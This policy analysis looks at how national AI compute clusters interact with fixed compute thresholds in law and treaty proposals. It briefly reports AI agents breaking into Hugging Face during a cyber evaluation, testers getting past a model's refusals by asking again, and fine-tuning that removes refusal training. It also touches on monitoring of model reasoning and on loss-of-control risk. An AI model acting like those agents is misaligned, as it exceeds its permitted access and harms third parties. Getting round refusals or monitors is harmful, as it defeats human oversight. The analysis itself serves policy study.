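A state can get a strong model from elsewhere, but it needs chips to run many copies. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run one copy. A state with 10,000 chips can therefore run far more copies of a downloaded model than an individual or a small group can.

A rough calculation shows how large that scale is. Generating one token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter, or 7.4e10 FLOP for a model the size of DeepSeek's R1, with 37 billion active parameters. If the chips reach 10% of their peak speed, which allows for the lower utilisation typical of generating text:

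10,000 × 9.9e14 × 0.10 / 7.4e10 ≈ 1.3e7 tokens per second

AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at The Last Ones. The example cluster could generate that many in about eight seconds, enough for more than 11,000 attempts a day.

Extra attempts partly make up for unreliability. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

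1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3, as for Mythos Preview in April, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Attempts on one target are not independent, though, because a real defender would notice some of the failures and respond. More attempts also don't help when the model can't do a necessary step. GLM-5.2 stalled after about a third of The Last Ones on average, and thousands of copies might stall at the same place. Many copies are more useful against many weak targets than against a single strong one.

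The number of AI copies a fixed cluster can run at a given level of ability should grow even if the state trains nothing. If the 3× yearly fall in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues estimate carries over to the state's own chips, a cluster that can run 1,000 copies today could run 27,000 equally capable copies in three years. This way for a fixed cluster to become more dangerous requires the fewest assumptions. The state would probably run short of useful targets and of people to act on the results long before it ran short of chips.

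A state with its own cluster also doesn't have to depend on a supplier. OpenAI can monitor how customers use its models and apply stricter controls to high-risk accounts. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These controls don't apply to a state that runs an open-weight model itself. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. AISI also notes that anyone who has a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

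A few chips are enough to run one copy of the model, so a state doesn't need 10,000 for this independence. The state needs a large cluster to keep improving the model after outside developers stop helping, or to specialise it for a purpose that no supplier would support.

### Whether defences can keep pace

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyber security, her examples include helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences and building the best models into common security software before attackers have equivalents. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers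 these as illustrations rather than expert recommendations.

Anthropic used the buffer in this way when it announced Mythos Preview. It also began an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The buffer may have been useful only briefly, because GPT-5.5, made by a company Anthropic does not control, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

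On the figures above, the buffer is two to four years for a state's own training run and four to seven months for open-weight models. Defenders should plan for the shorter period, which is enough to patch software whose makers respond quickly but probably not to replace old equipment in a power station. Toner proposes lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and delaying the release of open equivalents for a limited time. She admits that the buffer may still be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which the original developer could not undo.

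Writers disagree about how far adaptation can replace restriction. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that restricting access is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to controls on what models can do. The second view fits the evidence better, since delaying access gives defenders time to adapt.

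Defenders can also use stronger models than the attacker has. Pilz and colleagues give the example of security tools that find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Where a better model no longer helps much, the larger developers can still run more copies. The defenders' advantage over a fixed cluster grows every year because the gap between the cluster and the frontier keeps widening.

Pilz and colleagues also point out limits to this advantage. It is greatest against individuals and smaller against a state that can train models closer to the frontier. Companies may not build defensive tools unless governments pay for them, and automated defence may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human involvement. An attacker can also look for organisations that don't use a frontier model to defend themselves.

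In some fields, a better model may not help the defender enough. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. If so, the years of warning help only if governments use them to prepare measures that don't depend on finding a cure, such as screening and protective equipment.

### Misuse by the state

A state rich enough to own a national cluster can already do serious harm without AI, since it has intelligence services and perhaps a weapons programme. Other states deter it by threatening retaliation. An AI model does not remove that threat, but it may weaken deterrence by making attacks cheaper and harder to attribute. The evaluations above did not measure this.

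The change is probably largest for a country with many chips and few skilled hackers. A successful run on Zero Energy costs $168, so money would hardly limit the number of attacks, and such a country could attack on a scale that only the major cyber powers manage now. A major power already has skilled hackers, so a fixed cluster would change its position much less.

### Leakage to others

Once a state has trained a dangerous model, other people can use it without a large cluster. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy that in a little over two hours. Training also leaves many intermediate copies on different chips, and nobody yet knows how to prove to another government that all of them have been deleted, so a state that deleted its model might not reassure its rivals.

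The chance of a leak rises with the number of holders. Suppose each holder independently has a 2% chance of leaking its weights in a given year. With ten holders, the chance of at least one leak is 18% a year and 64% over five years. The 2% is only an illustration, but a new national operator could well be less secure than a leading company, which has had longer to learn how to protect its weights.

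Leakage matters only if the stolen model can do something public models cannot. Today, a nationally trained model would probably be weaker than the best open-weight models, so its theft would change little. The risk would become serious if developers stopped releasing their best weights, or if the state trained its model for a specialised and dangerous purpose.

### The model's own behaviour

A model can also cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. This happened at a leading developer with a large safety staff, and it involved many copies acting together. A state with a large cluster would probably use a capable model in the same way.

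According to OpenAI's safety overview, the company now monitors everything Astra does in a task, including its written reasoning, and blocks internal use until the model has passed an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it behaves as intended. A state that trains its own model would have to build the monitoring itself, run it on the same stock of chips, and be willing to stop a prestigious project if a test went badly.

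Leading developers will normally have run models of similar ability for years before a fixed cluster can train one, so a national team behind the frontier could learn from any failures those developers publish. But a differently trained model may fail in different ways, so the team would still need its own tests.

The adaptation argument is weakest for loss of control over AI systems. Toner leaves this risk out of the argument because societies have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people. In the worst case described by Pilz and colleagues, a leading developer finds that a model is uncontrollable and decides not to use it. Falling compute requirements would still bring the same model within reach of more and more developers, including the owners of clusters that had never grown, and any one of them could choose to run it.

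## Compute thresholds in law that stay fixed

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. Lawmakers use such thresholds because a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The threshold is 1e25 FLOP in the European Union and 1e26 FLOP in California and New York, where it takes effect on 1 January 2027 in New York's case. None of the three adjusts automatically, so a cluster whose run budget is below a threshold can train better models every year without coming under the law.

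### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They have to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP has such capabilities. In the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, the threshold is still 1e25 FLOP.

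According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers allocate chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. A provider can contest the presumption by using actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures do not exempt it from those duties, because the Commission considers that the underlying risk remains.

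The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, so the European threshold is less rigid than it looks. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria, which start with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the training compute. However, the standard is again equivalence to the most advanced models, and the Commission expects the level this requires to change as capabilities increase.

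The guidelines also set a second, lower threshold as an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. It is 1e23 FLOP for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. A speech-transcription model trained on 1e24 FLOP would still not count because it does only one narrow task, while an unusually versatile model trained on less than 1e23 FLOP would count.

The Commission can change the 1e25 threshold through a delegated act, secondary legislation that it adopts itself. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

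The Commission has been slow to use this power. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but gave work on the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed other parts of the law, but according to the National Law Review it left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable.

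### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), every developer of a frontier model must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

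Only the Legislature can change California's threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, considering how easily developers and outsiders can tell who is covered. The stated aim is for the definition to cover models at the frontier. The Legislature also recognised the problem that a fixed cluster poses. In AGORA's copy, it finds that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need additional legislation.

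New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows the Californian law. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same 1e26 threshold and $500 million tier as California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will recommend updates to the law each year from 2028. The office can also make rules to implement the act, but the text does not expressly allow it to change the threshold.

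The amendment also dropped a clause from an earlier New York State Senate text that covered models made by distilling a frontier model. The amended definition counts only computing power and does not mention the compute used to train a teacher model. A developer with a small cluster can therefore use a teacher trained on more than 1e26 FLOP to produce a strong student model that is far below the threshold.

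### The withdrawn federal rules

Before these state laws, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set two federal thresholds. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 1e26 operations, or more than 1e23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The example cluster could do 1e23 FLOP in seven hours. The order also allowed the Secretary of Commerce to redefine these technical conditions, which would have made the thresholds easier to update than any now in force.

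Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the order's separate hardware threshold as covering clusters capable of more than 1e20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. The example cluster peaks at 9.9e18 operations per second, about a tenth of that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The second instrument was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule the Commerce Department issued in the last days of the Biden administration. Among other things, it required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained on 1e26 operations or more. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Neither threshold was in place long enough for anyone to see how well it would have worked over time.

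### Whether these laws reach a state's own model

The AI Act can apply to a government, because its definition of a provider includes public authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. "Placing on the market" means supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free. The law would probably apply if a state sold access to its model in Europe, or if a state-backed company offered the model for download there to win customers. A ministry that trains a model and keeps it for its own use doesn't place it on the market, because it doesn't supply it to anybody.

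The act also leaves out research and development before a model reaches the market, and models made solely for scientific research. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, whoever develops them, so the act would not cover a model for an army's cyber unit. The limits of that exemption are unclear. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the exemption does not mention. A model shared by a police force and an intelligence service might therefore fall partly under the act.

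New York's law seems to exclude governments, because it applies to a "person" and the definition of that term ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The New York State Senate also exempted academic research at the state's universities and Empire AI, a publicly supported computing consortium whose cluster is the closest in the state to a national one. The law can still cover state-backed companies, but only if their models are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

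California's act does not define "person", so it is less clear whether a public agency could be a frontier developer. This may not matter much in practice for foreign governments, because American courts generally treat them as immune from lawsuits unless they act commercially.

Models that a state trains for its own security services are the most likely to worry other countries, but they fall outside all three laws, whatever the compute threshold. The thresholds can apply to state-backed models that are sold or released, such as those from SK Telecom and Sarvam AI.

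### When a national cluster crosses each line

At 40% utilisation, the example cluster delivers about 3.4e23 FLOP a day. It reaches 1e25 FLOP after 29 days and 1e26 after 292. The table repeats this calculation for the real clusters, assuming that each uses all its chips for one run.

| Cluster | Chips | Days to 1e25 FLOP | Days to 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 54 | 536 |
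| Worked case | 10,000 | 29 | 292 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 27 | 272 |
| State purchase of 2025, South Korea | 13,000 | 22 | 225 |
| National AI Computing Center, South Korea (target for 2028) | 15,000 | 19 | 195 |
| JUPITER, Germany and EuroHPC | 24,000 | 12 | 122 |

A 90-day run on any of these machines would exceed the European threshold, but none would reach the American one. The example cluster's run would use three times the European threshold and less than a third of the American one. Suppose a developer trains a model on exactly 1e26 FLOP today. If compute requirements fall 3× a year, the example cluster could start a 90-day run that would produce an equally capable model in about 13 months. At 6× a year it would take eight months, and at 20× less than five. Training that model would still take less than 1e26 FLOP, as would training every better model the cluster later produced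 in 90 days.

A state could still exceed the threshold with a long enough training run. If compute requirements fall 3× a year, the run length that gives the best model by a set date is about 11 months, which would use about 1.1e26 FLOP. If they fall 6× a year, the best length is under seven months, and the run stays below the threshold.

Continued training could also push a state over a compute threshold. Both American laws add the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run, and the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pretraining as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a state spent 90 days each year improving one model, the model's total compute would pass 1e26 in the fourth year. A state that started a new model every year would never reach 1e26, even if its latest model was just as good, so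 the law would treat two similar models differently because of how their developers scheduled the work.

None of the five national runs compared earlier exceeded even the European threshold by itself. The planned EUROPA model would require notification if it were the dense version considered earlier, which would need 3.6e25 FLOP, but not if it were the mixture-of-experts version, which would need about 3e24.

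### Capable models below the line

Developers need less compute to reach the same ability every year, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models it originally would have covered. To keep covering models with the ability that took 1e25 FLOP at the start, the threshold would have to fall to 1e25 / a^t FLOP after t years, where a is the factor by which compute requirements fall each year. The last column of the table shows how many H100s could complete a run of that size in 90 days.

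| Yearly fall in compute | Where the 1e25 line would have to be after two years | Time on the example cluster | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1e25 | 29 days | 3,250 |
| 3× | 1.1e24 | 3.2 days | 360 |
| 6× | 2.8e23 | 20 hours | 90 |
| 20× | 2.5e22 | 1.8 hours | 8 |

At 20×, the line would fall below the 1e23 threshold that the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The bottom row is realistic only for a skilled team with a strong teacher model.

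Comparable models already fall on opposite sides of the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, used only a third of the threshold compute, while Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier, exceeded the threshold at about 3.8e25 FLOP. The Commission could still designate a model like V3 by decision, but only if it noticed the model first.

Lowering the threshold to 2.5e22 FLOP wouldn't solve the problem, because it would cover many mediocre small models along with the rare excellent one. Most teams get much less out of that amount of compute than the most efficient teams do.

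### Ordinary models above the line

Growing budgets cause the opposite error. In 2023, only the best-funded laboratories could afford training runs above 1e25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens more models would probably pass it within months.

In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI forecasts that about ten notable models will have exceeded 1e26 FLOP by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 above 1e26, each with 90% confidence. They also expect the number of new models crossing each threshold to rise every year.

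Both forecasts assume that compute budgets keep growing roughly as they have. Their ranges are wide, so the predicted direction is much more reliable than the specific numbers. Even at the low end, a category meant for a handful of companies would contain about a hundred models in Europe.

The duties a developer takes on when its model crosses a compute threshold depend on the law. In California, a company with little revenue only has to publish a basic report and disclose incidents. In Europe, the full set of systemic-risk duties applies unless the Commission accepts that the model is not among the most advanced. As more ordinary models cross 1e25 FLOP, more providers will have good grounds to make that argument, and the Commission will have more such claims to assess.

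### One number cannot do both jobs

Whether it is a mistake for a law to cover an ordinary model above its compute threshold depends on the law's purpose. A model trained with 2e25 FLOP in 2028 will probably be far behind the frontier, but it should be at least as capable as a frontier model from 2023. A law meant for the most advanced models should exclude it, but a law meant for models with a dangerous ability should include it, along with newer models that reach the same ability with much less compute.

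Tracking the frontier and tracking a fixed ability require the threshold to move in opposite directions. If frontier compute grows 5× a year, a threshold that starts at 1e25 FLOP and follows the frontier will reach 2.5e26 after two years. If the compute required for a fixed ability falls 3× a year, a threshold that follows that ability will drop to 1.1e24 over the same period, which is 225 times lower. If requirements fell 6× a year, the two thresholds would be 900 times apart, and at 20× a year, 10,000 times apart.

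Existing laws mostly target the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that the threshold is updated so that it continues to single out these models, and California's Department of Technology has a similar instruction. Any change is therefore most likely to be an increase. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the European threshold to 1e26 and reviewing it periodically.

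Raising Europe's threshold from 1e25 to 1e26 would affect a fixed cluster more than leaving it unchanged. The current threshold covers a 90-day run on every machine in the first table, and the higher one would cover none of these runs. The increase would sensibly relieve the Commission of overseeing many ordinary models, but it would also remove the only current threshold that a national cluster is likely to cross.

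### Hooker's objection and the first filter

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argues that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation at run time can all make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. She also objects that governments did not justify the numbers they chose. When she wrote, no deployed model was known to exceed the American executive order's threshold of 1e26 operations, so the order relied on a guess about future models and did not address any harm from existing ones.

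Much of her evidence consists of small models that beat larger, older ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates that came out seven months earlier and has 22 times as many parameters. Falcon took only about five times as much compute to train, roughly 3.8e24 FLOP against 7.2e23, because its developers used 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta used about 15 trillion. A fivefold fall in seven months is still fast, though Falcon may have been an easy model to match. Both runs were also below every threshold discussed here except the Commission's 1e23, so the example shows that compute ranks models poorly, but not that a 1e25 threshold misses dangerous ones. DeepSeek-V3, released after her paper, is stronger evidence for her argument.

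Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which first appeared two months before Hooker's paper but answers her main point. They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not be the only basis for choosing safety measures. They argue that a threshold should serve as a first filter, identifying models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then determine what, if anything, the developer has to do. They think compute suits this role because it correlates with capability, developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders can in principle check it. No other measure they consider has all these advantages. They also want regulators to update thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes.

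On this view, ordinary models above the threshold are a minor problem if crossing it only triggers a notification and some tests, because a false alarm then means only some paperwork for the developer. The argument is convincing for new abilities, which usually appear first in the largest training runs. The European presumption and the Californian transparency rules largely work this way, although Europe's duties begin before anyone has examined the model.

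The filter does much less to limit the spread of existing abilities. Later evaluations can correct a false alarm but not a miss, because the regulator never sees the missed model. A fixed cluster reaches each ability after the frontier has and with less compute, so a filter set for the frontier will miss its models. Hooker's criticism is strongest here. The practical loss may be small, though, if open-weight models reach the same abilities first.

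### Fixed limits in an international agreement

The same problem would affect a treaty that banned training runs above some size. Scher and Thiergart use such a limit as their example and, citing Heim and Koessler, describe the size of a pretraining run as "sometimes a proxy for risk". To check compliance, inspectors would record what each chip does and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

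With a fixed limit of 1e25 FLOP, that task stays the same size, because a violator would always need the equivalent of about 3,250 H100s for 90 days. Inspectors could tolerate losing track of a smaller number. But the best model that a state could legally train would improve every year. If the parties lowered the limit to keep that model's ability constant, after two years inspectors would have to account for all but about 360 chips if compute requirements fell 3× a year, or all but about 90 if they fell 6× a year. Scher and Thiergart name algorithmic progress as one of the core difficulties of verification.

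Domestic laws do not yet provide even this level of checking. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical way to confirm them. A state that trained a model on its own cluster would usually report the figure to its own regulator.

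## Proposals for thresholds that follow algorithmic progress

A government that wants its rules to keep up with falling compute requirements can move the threshold, use compute only to select models for testing, or regulate developers or chips instead of models. One of these options would gradually release a fixed national cluster from any duties, and another would stop it from training large models at all.

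### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

A law could set a starting threshold of T FLOP and divide it by a fixed factor s every year, so that the threshold is T / s^t after t years. Lawmakers would not have to amend the law to keep it current. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that governments must lower a threshold once developers can train dangerous models with less compute than it allows.

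The schedule keeps the capability allowed under the threshold constant only if s matches the true rate a at which compute requirements fall. Otherwise, a model just under the threshold after t years is as capable as one that needed T × (a / s)^t FLOP at the start. The table starts at 1e25 FLOP and uses the range of estimates Barnett cites, 3× to 60× a year. The 13.4× schedule uses the geometric mean of the two ends of that range.

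| Yearly cut in the threshold | Threshold after two years (FLOP) | Ability just under it, in starting FLOP, if requirements fall 3× a year | The same, if they fall 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1e25 | 9e25 | 3.6e28 |
| 3× | 1.1e24 | 1e25 | 4e27 |
| 13.4× | 5.6e22 | 5e23 | 2e26 |
| 60× | 2.8e21 | 2.5e22 | 1e25 |

After two years, a 3× schedule could be 400 times too lenient, and a 60× schedule could be 400 times too strict. The compromise could be off by a factor of 20 in either direction. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a factor of 400 in compute corresponds to about one unit, which is nearly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A schedule that is too strict would burden people who pose no danger. A single H100 can deliver 2.8e21 FLOP in 82 days, so the 60× schedule would soon cover university experiments.

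Better measurement would help only partly, because the two ends of the range describe different developers, and no single schedule fits both.

For an ordinary national team, a 3× schedule would be wrong by at most a factor of four after two years, which is tolerable. It would also bring the state's training runs under the law even if they never grew. The threshold would fall below a run the size of Switzerland's Apertus after five months, one the size of South Korea's A.X K1 after 18 months, and even one as small as India's Sarvam-30B within three and a half years.

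### Tying the threshold to the largest run

A relative threshold rises as the largest training runs use more compute. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. They expect this count to be much steadier than the count under a fixed threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 1e26 threshold as intended to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

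The forecast is stable because developers have mostly used larger budgets to make the largest runs bigger, rather than to do more of them. Kumar and Manning assume that total AI compute grows about 4.1× a year and that training compute is divided among models of different sizes as it was from 2017 to 2023. Over that period, when models were grouped by size relative to the year's largest run, each group's share of compute changed little. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Google's Gemini Ultra used 90% of the training compute in their data. The count depends heavily on how concentrated the industry is. If the largest run uses half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it uses 5%, up to twenty can.

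A stable count helps regulators with limited staff, but the rule would release national clusters from duties one after another. Based on Grok 4, the line would be 5e25 FLOP, already above the example cluster's 90-day budget of 3.1e25. If frontier compute grows 5× a year, JUPITER's budget of 7.4e25 would fall below the line about three months after Grok 4. From then on, the state could train better models every year without duties. The rule may suit a law about new abilities, but not one meant to control who can reproduce existing abilities.

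A relative threshold also depends on information that regulators may lack. The leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so a regulator would need confidential reports from them to calculate the threshold. Other developers would have to plan a training run without knowing whether a rival's larger run would soon raise the threshold and exempt them.

### Testing what a model can do

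A capability trigger imposes duties when a model demonstrates a specified ability, such as attacking a defended company network without help. It follows algorithmic progress automatically because it applies regardless of how much compute the model took to train. Compute then serves only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes the same arrangement, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute and capability thresholds cannot replace each other.

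This would treat a fixed cluster more sensibly than either moving threshold, provided that the filter is low enough to include its models. A filter at 1e25 FLOP would have missed all five national runs compared earlier, while one at 1e23 would have included them. The lower filter would also stay effective longer. An ability that takes 1e27 FLOP today would require less than 1e23 after about eight years if requirements fall 3× a year, five years at 6×, and a little over two years at 60×. However, many more models would need at least a cheap first test.

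The tests themselves are the main weakness. Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. The timing of tests also matters, because a regulator that had tested the UAE's K2-V2 only after pretraining would have learned almost nothing about the finished model's scientific ability.

A more basic objection is that tests come after training, which is too late if a model is dangerous merely to possess. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit training by ability but use compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will do. This objection is weaker for a fixed cluster than for the frontier, because by the time the cluster can train a dangerous model, evaluators will usually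 know from similar models what to look for and roughly how much compute a competent team needs to train one.

A state's own model needs an independent tester. Sarvam AI's published scores were better than independent results, while under a capability trigger a developer would have the opposite incentive, to score low. Independent testing is difficult between countries. According to Scher and Thiergart, the parties have to be sure that the tester has the right model, that neither side's secrets leak, and that the tests are effective. They think current chips may not be secure enough to guarantee the first two conditions against a well-resourced state.

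A law could instead apply to a model only once there is evidence of harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls triggers based on observed impact promising, but notes that developers may not have information about a model's impact, especially for open models that other people run. A state that uses its model in secret would produce even less public evidence.

### Duties on large developers

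Some authors would regulate companies instead of models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes this, arguing that any threshold based on a model goes out of date quickly, even one designed to adjust. For example, developers now do large-scale reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model, which changes what a model-based rule has to measure. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) likewise proposes that frontier AI laws cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A law could define "large" by revenue or by spending on AI, and lawmakers would not have to correct either number each time someone finds a better training method.

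The heavier duties in California's Senate Bill 53 depend on both compute and revenue. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was under discussion. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and replaced it with a yearly report that makes recommendations. Regulation would have been the quickest way to keep the law up to date with algorithmic progress.

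A state laboratory could easily fall outside a law with a revenue threshold, because it may have no revenue. A threshold based on spending would work only slightly better. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost the state around $310 million, paid once. A yearly spending threshold might cover the laboratory in the year it bought the chips but not in later years, while its models kept improving on the same hardware.

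A revenue test could sort the five national runs arbitrarily. The university teams in Switzerland and the UAE and the startup Sarvam AI would probably fall below any revenue threshold meant for large companies, while SK Telecom would probably exceed it because of its telephone business. The California report notes that a company-based threshold can cover large firms in other industries that are only exploring AI.

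*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET, points out that the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a purely compute-based threshold set at that level automatically exempts developers who can't afford such runs. The exemption becomes less safe as methods improve, because the same money buys a more capable model. To cover a state laboratory reliably, a law would have to name public bodies or count the chips a developer controls.

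### Limits on chips in the MIRI draft

The most detailed such proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. MIRI favours an international halt to the development of more capable AI because it expects artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The treaty is meant to last until developers can build such systems safely, which could take decades.

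It limits both the size of training runs and the size of unmonitored clusters. The limits on training are:

| Training compute | What the draft requires | Time to reach it on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1e24 FLOP | Ban on new training runs | 2.9 days |
| Above 1e23 FLOP | Ban on further training of models that predate the treaty | 7 hours |
| 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP | Approval before the run, monitoring, and only methods on an approved list | 42 minutes |
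| Below 1e22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | – |

Any set of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to fit the training limits. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 1e22 FLOP and about two years to reach 1e24. Inspectors could monitor the declared facilities with cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and later perhaps with mechanisms built into the chips. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models.

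The example cluster is 625 times larger than the limit. It could keep operating as a monitored facility for running models, but its largest permitted new training run would last about three days. Apertus, K2-V2 and A.X K1 would have been illegal. The two Sarvam models would have needed written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The ban would cut the cluster's 90-day run budget by a factor of 31. This would be a severe restriction at first, but if methods kept improving 3× a year, a legal run could achieve as much after about three years as the cluster's full budget can today. At 6× a year, it would take less than two years.

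Scher and colleagues set their proposed ban slightly below the compute used for strong models of 2025, partly to leave a margin for algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3e24 FLOP, three times the threshold, so the margin covers one year of progress at 3× per year. It may already have been used up if the scores Sarvam AI claims for its larger model are right.

Under the draft treaty, a technical body would revise the thresholds based on what monitored runs showed about how capable a model a given amount of compute can produce, rather than lower them on a fixed schedule. This is better than a formula written years in advance because the body can respond to evidence. Its director could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's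 first members, each with a veto, so either could keep an outdated threshold in force.

Thresholds become harder to revise as they fall. Scher and colleagues point out that if training requirements fall 3× a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would drop below two after two years and to about one after two and a half. If requirements fell 6× a year, the limit would reach one chip after about 19 months, and at 60× a year it would take about eight months. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually ordinary computers.

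### Why the draft also restricts research

To prevent this, the draft restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI or make such AI much more capable. It also covers training across many small sites and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international body would decide which projects may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

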